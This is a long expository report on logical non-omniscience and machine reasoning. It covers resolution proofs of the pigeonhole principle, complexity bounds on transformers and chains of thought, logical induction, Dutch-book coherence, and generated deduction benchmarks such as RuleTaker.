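Suppose someone claims to have put n+1 pigeons into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. The claim is impossible, but it can be split into clauses that could each be true on its own. Each pigeon needs a clause that it sits in hole 1, or hole 2, or any other hole up to n, for a total of n+1 clauses. Each hole also needs a clause for every pair of pigeons, that they do not both sit there, which adds n²(n+1)/2 clauses. The total is 3 + 6 = 9 clauses for two holes and 11 + 550 = 561 for ten.

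*Resolution* is a proof method with a single rule: from "x or y" and "not x, or z", infer "y or z". For three pigeons A, B and C, "A1" means that A is in hole 1, and so on. From "A1 or A2" and "not A1, or not B1", resolution yields "A2, or not B1", which means that if B is in hole 1, then A is in hole 2. C would also have to be in hole 2, so three more steps yield "not B1". Four similar steps yield "not B2". Two final steps combine these results with "B1 or B2" to reach a contradiction, so ten steps are enough.

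If n+1 pigeons are put in n places, at least two must share. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of this fact grows exponentially in length with n, and his theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Better search cannot overcome this limit for a reasoner restricted to resolution, because there is no short proof to find. But someone who can count sees immediately that the pigeons must share, because they would otherwise need n+1 places.

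How hard an inference is depends on the proof system. A better set of rules may help Bjerring and Skipper's reasoner far more than extra steps would. Many standard programs for testing consistency search in ways that resolution can reproduce, so they can't refute large sets of pigeonhole clauses in a reasonable time, even though these are easy to refute in words.

### A test based on the size of proofs

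Artemov and Kuznets use proof length to test theories of knowledge for omniscience. They have in mind an agent like a correctly written program, limited only by time and memory. They complain that awareness sets, impossible worlds and similar devices merely allow or block each piece of knowledge, without explaining why adults can master noughts and crosses but not chess. The two games differ in how much reasoning they require, so Artemov and Kuznets want the length of a claim to knowledge to reflect the length of the proof behind it.

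Their test has two versions:

- A theory passes the weak test if there is a polynomial P such that, whenever "the agent knows F" is valid in the theory, F has a proof no longer than P(m), where m is the length of the sentence "the agent knows F".
- It passes the strong test if a polynomial-time program can construct a proof of F from that sentence.

Standard epistemic logic fails both tests, given the usual conjectures in complexity theory. There, "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F and is valid whenever F is. If the logic passed the weak test, every valid formula would have a proof of polynomial length, and NP would equal co-NP. If it passed the strong test, P would equal NP. Limiting the agent's automatic knowledge to the axioms does not help, because she can still derive all the same theorems.

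One of their alternatives has a separate operator for "the agent can learn F in n steps" and counts n towards the length of the formula. It passes the weak test if proof length is measured in lines. A form of *justification logic* passes the strong test. Its claims to knowledge record which axioms and rules the agent used, so a program can rebuild the proof from that record.

The test is about how a theory represents knowledge and does not predict which theorems a given agent will miss. It also accepts any polynomial bound, including n¹⁰⁰, which no computer could manage for long inputs. Artemov and Kuznets apply it only to knowledge of theorems and leave knowledge that depends on premises, as in the wet-streets example, for future work.

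### What a language model can compute in one pass

Almost all current language models are *transformers*, networks with a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the network updates a list of numbers for every word of the text, using a mechanism called *attention* to draw on other words. One pass through all the layers produces one *token*, a word or piece of a word. A longer text gives each layer more words to update but adds no layers, so any step-by-step work the model does in one pass has to fit into the same number of layers.

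William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this into a theorem in 2023. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates it with its assumptions. If the number of layers is fixed, the length of the text is at most polynomial in n, and the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits, then circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute the result of a single pass. A TC⁰ circuit has polynomially many gates, arranged in a number of layers that doesn't grow with the input. Its gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and each can read any number of inputs.

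TC⁰ circuits can count using majority gates, so they can easily compare eleven pigeons with ten holes. Horn-clause inference is probably too hard for them. It is P-complete, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in P. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, note that under standard assumptions a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it perfectly in one pass.

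Even a simple chain of conditionals can be hard to follow in a single pass. If we draw each "if p then q" as an arrow from p to q, then p₁₀₀₁ follows from p₁ if a path of arrows connects them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that one pass cannot solve this *reachability* problem in general if TC⁰ differs from the class NC¹, which is likely but unproved. An ordinary program needs little computation to follow the thousand conditionals, but the work is sequential, which makes it hard for a single pass.

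### What written steps add

When a model writes a chain of thought, each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a thousand tokens give a thousand passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal compared this process with a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, and *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) summarizes their result. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t(n) steps, where t(n) is at least n, then some transformer solves it with a number of written steps proportional to t(n). Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce t(n) written steps in roughly t(n)² time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the transformer cannot store the machine's memory tape, so it writes a history of the computation into its text. The theorem assumes numbers with logarithmically many bits, an idealized attention that averages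 equally over the best-matching positions, and an adjusted way of rescaling numbers between layers.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that store each number in a constant number of bits. A single pass of these models is even weaker, limited to a class called AC⁰, whose circuits cannot count. Writing out polynomially many steps again takes the model beyond that class. But Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that NP-hard problems, which include propositional consistency, cannot be solved with chains of thought of polynomial length unless P equals NP.

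Le and colleagues prove that, for any well-behaved function r(n) of at least n and any ε above zero, some problems can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε) written steps but not in r(n). For instance, some problem can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in any constant multiple of n. They start from the two-way comparison with Turing machines, which on its own shows a difference in power only between widely different chain lengths, and sharpen it by padding inputs with blank symbols. They keep Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions and add some of their own. The result does not cover chains shorter than the input, and it does not identify which everyday problems need long chains.

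Amiri and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of written steps needed for particular problems. For *parity*, deciding whether a string of n bits contains an even number of 1s, the number is at least proportional to n. The same holds for finding the middle digit of a product or the median of a list. For reachability, deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another, it is at least proportional to the number of arrows times the logarithm of the number of points. The proofs use no unproved conjecture, but they assume *hard attention*, in which each attention unit takes information from exactly one position, and the bounds concern the worst case.

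The proof shows that if the chain is much shorter than the input, one can fix some of the input bits so that the attention units attend only to those bits and the answer no longer depends on the rest. Such a model cannot compute parity, because flipping any one of the remaining bits changes the correct answer.

Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit the flow of information. In their model, wherever the text is cut, only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of tokens from before the cut can influence each new token. The number of written steps must then grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks: reachability, *majority* (deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s) and *triplet matching* (deciding whether the last number in a list and two earlier ones add up to a multiple of a given number). In their tests, GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly linearly with the input.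 Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and performance fell substantially when the token budget was too small.

### Why a theorem does not settle what a model will do

These two models make different predictions about parity. In the model with a limited flow of information, parity needs no written steps, because one bit can summarize everything before the cut. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of a single pass with the behaviour of small trained transformers and large language models, and found that none of the theories fitted. Small transformers learned majority, although theories based on hard attention or limited information flow predict that it is hard. They could not fit even their training examples for parity, although TC⁰ circuits can compute it.

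Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. This makes sense, because a theorist can show that a task is easy by constructing one transformer by hand, which training may never find. But a correct prediction of failure can still come with the wrong explanation. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure on parity to the training process, whereas several of the theories attribute it to what transformers can express.

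Most of the bounds also concern the worst case. He and colleagues note that a shallow circuit may fail on some inputs of every length and still be right on all but a vanishing fraction. They therefore look for problems that are hard on typical inputs. In their main example, the input is a list of n rearrangements of five objects, each from a fixed set of 60, and the task is to find the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order. Each step is a table lookup. They argue that on long random lists, one pass can do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. Since this problem belongs to NC¹, the claim can hold only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

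Small transformers that wrote out the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When He et al. replaced the written steps with irrelevant text, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about chance. Models trained to answer without written steps could track about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

The results for larger models fit the theorem less well than He and colleagues suggest. Even with a full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, was right on 62% of lists of four rearrangements and 29% of lists of eight. The comparison with Turing machines shows only that some transformer could use a chain to solve the problem. Without a chain, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%, but the models did equally badly on two related puzzles that TC⁰ circuits can solve, and the limit on one pass cannot explain those failures.

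Theorems about how computation grows with input length also do not rule out success on short inputs. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on Horn-clause problems with a depth of up to 6. As they increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, immediate answers became about as accurate as answers after written steps. On problems deeper than those in training, answers with written steps remained more accurate. The problems were artificial, and the models received labels that marked facts, conditions and conclusions.

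Finally, a model can pass its premises to an outside solver. The bounds on passes and written steps do not cover the solver's work, and Amiri and colleagues suggest tools as one way around impractically long chains. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tries to turn such bounds into a practical threshold beyond which a model must delegate. NP-completeness and undecidability still limit the solver, and if the model translates the premises wrongly, a correct solver will answer the wrong question. Arkoudas objects that delegation is circular because planning what to delegate already takes reasoning. This seems right when planning is the hard part, but a short loop can write out 561 pigeonhole clauses, which is far easier than refuting them by resolution.

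### Arkoudas's argument against reliable reasoning

Arkoudas considers computational complexity the strongest reason, before any testing, to doubt that language models can reason reliably. Reasoning in first-order logic is undecidable, and most easier kinds of reasoning still take exponential or substantial polynomial time. He concludes that no language model, however large or well trained, will ever solve every reasoning problem.

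The conclusion is true, but it applies to every computer program. Arkoudas himself gives two replies on behalf of language models. First, practical problems often have structure that algorithms can exploit, which is why solvers for NP-complete problems work well on many real inputs. Second, humans cannot solve every problem either, so a system that reasoned like a well-trained engineer would be impressive enough. He ends up treating the matter as empirical, and argues that GPT-4's failure on all 21 test problems in 2023 shows that it could not reason.

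His argument also doesn't distinguish solving every problem from being reliable. A program that proves what it can in the time available, and otherwise answers "don't know", never asserts a falsehood, even about undecidable questions. Complexity theory implies that such a program will miss conclusions, but gives no reason to expect false ones unless something leads it to answer without a proof.

The theory also does not explain the errors that Arkoudas found. Asked to multiply 1405 by 1421, GPT-4 gave 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. Multiplication takes polynomial time, so undecidability cannot be the cause. Amiri and colleagues prove a bound for the middle digits of a product, which is more relevant because GPT-4 got the first four digits and the last one right. They saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained on binary multiplication, but one example from GPT-4 is weak evidence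 that the cause was the same.

### Errors to expect

A language model that answers immediately should be good at spotting explicit contradictions. In the model of limited information flow, deciding whether two lists share an item takes no written steps, and looking for a statement whose negation is also present is much the same task. But triplet matching needs more written steps as the input grows, so a contradiction among three statements, no two of which conflict, should be harder to notice, especially in a long text.

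Immediate answers should also get worse as a deduction gets deeper, though models with more layers should handle deeper deductions. Writing out the steps should help, but failures should return under a tight token limit. When finding a hidden contradiction requires search, even very long chains of thought should fail on the worst cases, though perhaps not on ordinary ones. Models should also be more likely to solve a pigeonhole problem by counting when it is stated in plain words than when it is written as 561 clauses with meaningless names.

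A complete proof should be easier to judge than a bare claim, but He and colleagues point out that a model grading a proof in one pass can check only steps that follow from a limited number of earlier ones by a shallow computation. If the proof skips a long calculation, the model would have to redo it, so it would probably often miss errors there.

A model can solve a long problem and then miss a two-step inference from premises in its prompt. The inference takes almost no time, fits easily into one pass and needs hardly any written steps, so these computational limits don't explain the error. The cause must be what the model learned or how the question was posed.

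## Probabilities for statements that are not yet proved

So far, this report has treated belief as yes or no. But people who cannot settle a mathematical question often have a view on how likely each answer is. For example, Yitang Zhang's 2014 bound on the gap between primes did not prove the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Logical Induction* that the bound still tempted them to raise their *credence* in the conjecture, which is their degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

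Someone who knows which program a computer is running may still be unable to predict its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see. Or they may know everything about the program but not have worked out the answer, for example if it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking for longer can resolve the uncertainty about π, but not about the coin. Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well but does not allow any about π.

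### Why probability requires certainty about theorems

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, extend their step-counting model of belief to credences. They trace the difficulty to two rules that follow from the axioms of probability:

- Every tautology has credence 1.
- If A logically entails B, the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A.

If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B is true in every case where A is true. The probability of B is the probability of A plus that of any cases where B is true without A.

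Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. There is no possible world where "1 + 1 = 2" is true and this fact about π is false, so under the rules of probability, anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, they must be certain of that. A credence of 0.1 seems sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit, but it breaks these rules in either case. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem as early as 1950.

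### Early repairs

Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He and several later writers relaxed the rule that if A entails B, credence in B must be at least as high as credence in A, so that it applies only once someone has proved the entailment. This removes the unreasonable demand for logical omniscience, but it doesn't determine what credence to have in B before the proof.

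In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking replaced logical possibility with *personal* possibility. A statement is personally possible for someone if she does not know that it is false. His theory requires her credence in B to be at least as high as her credence in A only if she knows that "A and not B" is false. Hacking did not require her knowledge to be closed under any rule, even modus ponens, because he thought such requirements led "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Skipper and Bjerring object that his theory therefore puts no limit on how incompetent a reasoner can be.

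Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal came from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and the explanation counted in the theory's favour. But a logically omniscient physicist would have seen at once what the theory implied about Mercury, so there would have been nothing to discover. Garber restricted a reasoner's credences to the sentences relevant to her current problem. He also treated "A entails B" as a simple sentence that could have a credence between 0 and 1, so that the reasoner could learn it later.

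The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that even a small language contains extremely complicated tautologies, since "and", "or" and "not" can combine its sentences without limit, and that Garber's reasoner must be certain of them all. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss consequences mainly because their resources for reasoning are limited, not because their vocabulary is small. They list as a related approach a 2004 paper by the logician Haim Gaifman on limited resources and the probabilities of arithmetical statements.

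### A Dutch book

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell shares in any statement at a price equal to her credence in it. A *Dutch book* is a set of these bets on which she loses money overall, whatever happens.

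Say her credences are 0.9 in A, 0.9 in "if A then B" and 0.6 in B. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A trader sells her one share in A and one in "if A then B", and buys one share in B from her. The trader receives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 at the start. The shares then pay out as follows:

| Case | Trader pays on A | Trader pays on "if A then B" | Trader receives on B | Trader's profit |
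|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A true, B false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A false, B true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| A and B both false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The trader makes at least 0.2 on three shares, or 0.067 per share. The reasoner's credence in B is too low. There is a 0.1 chance that A is false and a 0.1 chance that "if A then B" is false, so the chance that both are true is at least 0.8. B is true whenever they both are, so her credence in B should be at least 0.8. It should also be at most 0.9, because B entails "if A then B".

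In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a short proof of a known result that the largest guaranteed profit per share equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Here, the reasoner could become coherent by lowering her credences in A and "if A then B" to 0.833 and raising her credence in B to 0.667. This changes each credence by 0.067, which is the smallest adjustment that would be enough.

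The Dutch book argument requires too much of a limited reasoner, who would have to be logically omniscient to avoid every Dutch book. Eells pointed out that a bookmaker can set up a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, someone who has calculated it can buy shares in that statement from the reasoner at 0.1 and be certain to profit.

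Hacking suggested that we should blame a reasoner only for losing to a bookmaker who knows no more than she does. Eells answered that the bookmaker will then miss any incoherence she misses, so she counts as rational however obvious the incoherence is. This objection works if the bookmaker's abilities are a copy of hers, but not if we limit the bookmaker's computing power independently of what she has noticed, as logical induction does.

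### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes a reasoner who revises her credences every day while a slow program searches for proofs.

The program keeps a growing list of *proved sentences*. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to predict what the program will prove later.

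Each day, she sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and the price is her credence in that sentence. If she prices Goldbach's conjecture at 0.75, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 0.75.

A *trader* is a program that uses the day's prices and all the earlier ones to choose what to buy and sell. For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence with that of its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so its time limit grows each day. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, without a sudden switch from buying to selling.

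Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so shares in them can't be valued by waiting for a payout. Instead, we consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the proved sentences true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 0.2 and ten in ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the program proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least 10, even if the program never proves either φ or ψ. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on a proof, market prices would only reflect which sentences are provable. Valuing shares by these assignments lets unprovable sentences have prices above 0 and keeps the prices of a sentence and its negation adding up to 1.

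A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit over time. For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 0.5, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 0.5 each day until the sentence is on the list, and gains 0.5 every day after that.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books because the reasoner may lose money to a trader, as long as her total losses are bounded.

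### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate such prices. Their algorithm sets prices so that a given trader can make almost no profit, then applies the same method to all the traders at once.

With one trader, the algorithm needs prices at which the trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, since neither can make money. These are the prices left unchanged by a rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying lists of prices until the trader's profit on day n can be at most 2⁻ⁿ. The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the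 total profit always stays below 1.

The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" shows why a trader's trades should vary continuously with the price. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and the trader should buy. Otherwise it is false and the trader should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would trade at every price. A continuous trader must have some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

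The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one, working through a list of them and adding one more each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales back their orders so that no copy can lose more than its budget. It then adds up all the orders, giving a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ to the copy of trader k with budget b. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than 2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm sets its prices so that the combined trader cannot exploit the market, which means that no trader on the list can exploit it either.

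### Patterns matter more than proof length

The main result for non-omniscience is called *provability induction*. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out an endless sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Then the probability the reasoner assigns to φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For large n, the reasoner assigns φₙ a probability near 1 by day n even if its proof only appears on day 2ⁿ.

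To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 0.99. A trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, collect 1 and start again. It would gain at least 0.01 each time without risking more than one share, so it would exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input, but this may take an enormous time. Writing down the claim takes hardly any time, so a logical inductor learns to believe these claims long before anyone could check them. It also learns to give the three possible outputs for each input credences that add up to about 1, even while it can't tell which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved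 formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

The result is the opposite of what a step-counting model predicts. A theorem with a very long proof can be easy to believe if it belongs to a family that a fast rule generates. But this confidence comes from experience with similar statements and doesn't give the reasoner a proof.

A logical inductor learns how often claims of a given kind are true when no fast rule predicts which ones are. One example is a sequence of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, where the positions grow so quickly that nobody could calculate each digit in time. If no efficient method can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than usual, the probability the inductor assigns to each new claim approaches 0.1. Once the inductor has calculated the digit, that probability moves to 0 or 1. Ordinary probability theory rules out a credence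 of 0.1, although it is the best one available before then.

### What the guarantees leave out

Provability induction does not specify how long learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could set every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and still meet the logical induction criterion. A finite record of a system's answers therefore cannot show that the system violates the criterion, so the criterion is hard to use as a test of a real system.

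The algorithm is also far too slow to use because it searches for prices by trial and error while tracking a growing number of traders. It does not select which questions are worth the computation. Its inventors call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

Even with unlimited time, a logical inductor would not become certain of some true statements. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the Peano axioms don't prove it. For each even number above 2, a short calculation finds two primes that add up to it, so the inductor's credence in each case converges to 1. Yet its credence in the conjecture converges to something below 1, because it converges to 1 only for sentences the axioms prove. In 1964, Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's credence in a general claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees all its instances. No computable method can both satisfy this condition and be coherent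 in the limit.

### Logical uncertainty in agent foundations

*Agent foundations* is research on the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, with the aim of making AI systems easier to understand and trust. Standard models of rational choice assume logical omniscience, so they are of little help in understanding an agent that cannot work out everything its own program implies. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider an AI system that must predict what other programs will do, or reason about its own beliefs and its effects on the world. They argue that formal logic handles self-reference badly and that probability theory handles logical uncertainty badly. They call logical induction a first step towards a theory that can handle both.

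By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, a consistent formal system that is strong enough to describe its own proofs can't prove that everything it proves is true. But "Logical Induction" shows that a logical inductor can trust its future credences in an approximate sense. Roughly, its present credence in φ, given that its future credence in φ will be above 0.8, is at least about 0.8. This holds only if it knows its future credence imprecisely. With exact knowledge, its present credence could be more accurate than its future credence for sentences such as "my credence in this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.8".

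It is less clear how well logical induction would help an agent make decisions. Suppose an agent is a fixed program that will choose option a. To compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if it chose b, although its code implies that it won't. Ordinary logic allows any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. People can still give sensible answers about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors would do as well.

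"Logical Induction" expresses the hope that engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can compare their shortcuts with an algorithm that behaves well in theory. The hope is reasonable, but the lack of bounds on how long the algorithm takes to give good credences weakens it. To learn anything about a particular system today, engineers would need to know how good a logical inductor's credences are after a given amount of computation.

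### Limiting steps instead of time

Skipper and Bjerring keep the impossible worlds from their theory of belief and give each world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A reasoner's credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. As before, reasoning for n steps adds statements to the impossible worlds, but it doesn't change any world's weight.

They prove weaker versions of the two rules that require logical omniscience. If B follows from A in n steps, an agent can make her credence in B at least as high as her credence in A by reasoning for n steps. If a tautology has a proof of at most n steps, she can become certain of it.

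In the Dutch book example, the worlds where A and "if A then B" are both true have a total weight of at least 0.8. B may be missing from some of them, so her credence in B can be only 0.6. One application of modus ponens adds B to all of them and raises her credence in B to at least 0.8. Her original credences therefore came from unfinished reasoning.

However, since reasoning only adds statements to worlds, it can raise a credence but never lower one. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.4 in "not B". After she corrects the first incoherence by raising her credence in B to 0.8, her credence in "not B" is still 0.4, so the two add up to 1.2. A trader can sell her a share in each for a total of 1.2 and pay out exactly 1. The model needs some way for her to remove a world once she finds a contradiction in it.

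The philosophers Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes what a reasoner can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who drew every inference within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities, just as someone who gathered all the available evidence would mostly collect junk. Their reply seems right about which inferences to draw. But the theory also doesn't specify what credence she should have in a statement before she infers anything about it, whereas under logical induction she should have credence 0.1 in each possible value of an unknown digit of π.

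### Limiting how many statements a trader can combine

Dragonevskiy's September 2026 preprint limits traders by the number of statements they can bet on together. A trader at level 2 can bet jointly on a statement and its negation, or on two wordings of the same claim. At level 3, it can also use modus ponens, with one share each in A, "if A then B" and B. Higher levels allow longer chains of inference.

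A level-3 trader can make a Dutch book against the credences 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, but a level-2 trader cannot, because any two of the credences are coherent on their own.

Dragonevskiy calls these levels a *ladder*. The largest guaranteed profit never falls as k rises, since a trader at a higher level can still make all the simpler bets. For any fixed k, a program can check in polynomial time whether a set of credences is safe from traders at that level. Checking that all the credences are coherent together is NP-complete, a result Dragonevskiy credits to earlier work. Even at a fixed level, the check can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 statements, a program that tried every group would check about 166 million groups of three, or about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

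Dragonevskiy defines a language model's *understanding* of some vocabulary as how high the model can go on this ladder before a trader makes more than a small fixed profit. One can accept the mathematics without accepting this definition, since a reasoner with very coherent credences may still be wrong about everything.

The level a trader needs depends on which credences the reasoner has stated. Suppose she is certain of p₁ and of the nine conditionals leading from it to p₁₀, but also certain that p₁₀ is false. If she has no credences in p₂ to p₉, only a trader who combines all eleven statements can be sure of a profit, because any ten of her opinions could be true together. But if she also states credences in p₂ to p₉, her credences must fall from 1 to 0 over the nine steps from p₁ to p₁₀, so at least one step is a drop of 1/9 or more. A level-3 trader can exploit that step for at least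 0.037 per share.

With a thousand conditionals, her probabilities could fall by as little as 0.001 at each step, and the guaranteed profit at each step would be only 0.0003 per share. A test that ignored such small amounts would pass every step, even though she is certain of the premises and completely rejects their conclusion. Probabilities that are nearly coherent within small groups of statements can therefore be far from coherent overall.

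### How doubts add up

The lower bound of 0.8 on B came from adding a doubt of 0.1 about A to a doubt of 0.1 about "if A then B". Likewise, in any valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about the premises, but no larger. Dragonevskiy credits this result to Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams, who worked on it in the 1960s and 1970s.

With twenty premises at 0.95 each, the doubts add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the lower bound on the conclusion is 0, which rules nothing out. At 0.99 each, the lower bound would be 0.8. Premises at 0.95 may never all be true together. This happens if there are twenty equally likely situations and a different premise is false in each, because every premise is then true in nineteen of the twenty and has a credence of 0.95. If the premises were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 0.36.

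A coherent reasoner can therefore be confident of each premise and still doubt or even reject the conclusion. If "believes" means having a credence above 0.9, she fails to believe some consequences of what she believes, although she has credence 1 in every theorem. She hasn't overlooked the inference, since she is certain that the conclusion is true if all the premises are, but she doubts that all the premises are true.

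Dragonevskiy also claims that a trader can exploit overconfidence in a derived conclusion. This is true only if the credence exceeds an upper limit, such as 0.9 for B in the earlier example. Confidence in a conclusion can be coherent even if an argument for it is weak, since there may be other reasons to believe it.

This does not excuse a reasoner who misses theorems that follow from axioms she is certain of. If every axiom has credence 1, the doubts about them add up to 0, however long the proof is. A longer proof offers more chances of a slip, which is a reason to doubt that someone carried it out correctly, but standard probability still requires credence 1 in the theorem. Dragonevskiy's version of the result allows a small error δ at each step, which can grow to nδ over n steps. However, δ only measures how far the credences depart from coherence, so it does not justify the departure.

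This affects how to interpret tests of AI systems. If a model must treat every premise of a puzzle as true, accumulated doubt about the premises can't justify low confidence in a conclusion many steps away. If the premises are facts the model learned in training, and it gives each a fairly high probability but not certainty, some loss of confidence is reasonable.

### Errors on long, short and unfamiliar problems

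Logical induction implies that a system with enough experience will be right about statements from a familiar family, even when their proofs are very long, and may be confident in statements it cannot prove. Its errors should mostly be on isolated statements that fit no pattern it could use. For these, it should rely on frequencies, so it will be wrong about individual digits of π but right about how often each digit occurs.

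A two-step inference can be written as a theorem of the form "if these premises are true, so is this conclusion", and a simple program can generate endless examples. A logical inductor would eventually learn them all. A model that keeps missing such inferences therefore isn't behaving like a logical inductor that has had time to learn, although no finite number of misses would violate the logical induction criterion.

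In Skipper and Bjerring's theory, errors still occur on proofs longer than n steps. When the proof is shorter, a reasoner's low credence in the conclusion should rise given a chance to think, but mistaken confidence should never fall.

Dragonevskiy's ladder implies that the number of statements one has to combine matters most. A system that is coherent only at level 2 will give a statement and its negation credences that add up to 1, so it will avoid explicit contradictions. It may still have hidden contradictions among three or more statements. Dragonevskiy predicts that a model trained against traders at one level will become coherent on new examples at that level, but not at the next.

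Accumulated doubt about premises should lower a model's confidence in a conclusion as the number of uncertain premises grows, and have no effect when the premises are certain. A test could give a model the same chain of conditionals twice, once with every premise stipulated as true and once with each described as 95% likely. If the model's confidence in the conclusion falls equally in both versions, the cause is a limit on its reasoning.

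## Experiments that lengthen the deduction

If a reasoner has a limit on steps or effort, it should make more errors as the deduction gets deeper. To test this, researchers generate puzzles with a program that makes up facts and rules, works out what follows from them, and records how many steps each conclusion takes. They can then ask a model about a conclusion at any depth, and they already know the right answer. They can also generate new puzzles for each test, so that the model cannot have memorized the answers.

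### The first generated puzzles

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, introduced RuleTaker, a collection of puzzles in simple English with up to 16 facts and 9 rules. In one puzzle, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. Whether Bob is green is a depth-2 question, because deriving the answer takes two rules. Clark and colleagues trained an early transformer to answer "true" or "false" immediately. After training on depths up to 3, it got 97.6% of the depth-5 questions right. After training on depths up to 2, it got 37.2% right, which is worse than guessing. RuleTaker treats any statement that does not follow as false, so this second model had probably learned to answer "false" whenever it could not derive a statement in a few steps.

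The system in *ProofWriter* (2020) builds long proofs by deriving conclusions that are one step away, adding them to the text and repeating. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which lets researchers translate a model's chain of thought into a formal proof and check each step. GPT-3 and a related model usually got the individual steps right, but when several valid steps were available, they did not explore them systematically.

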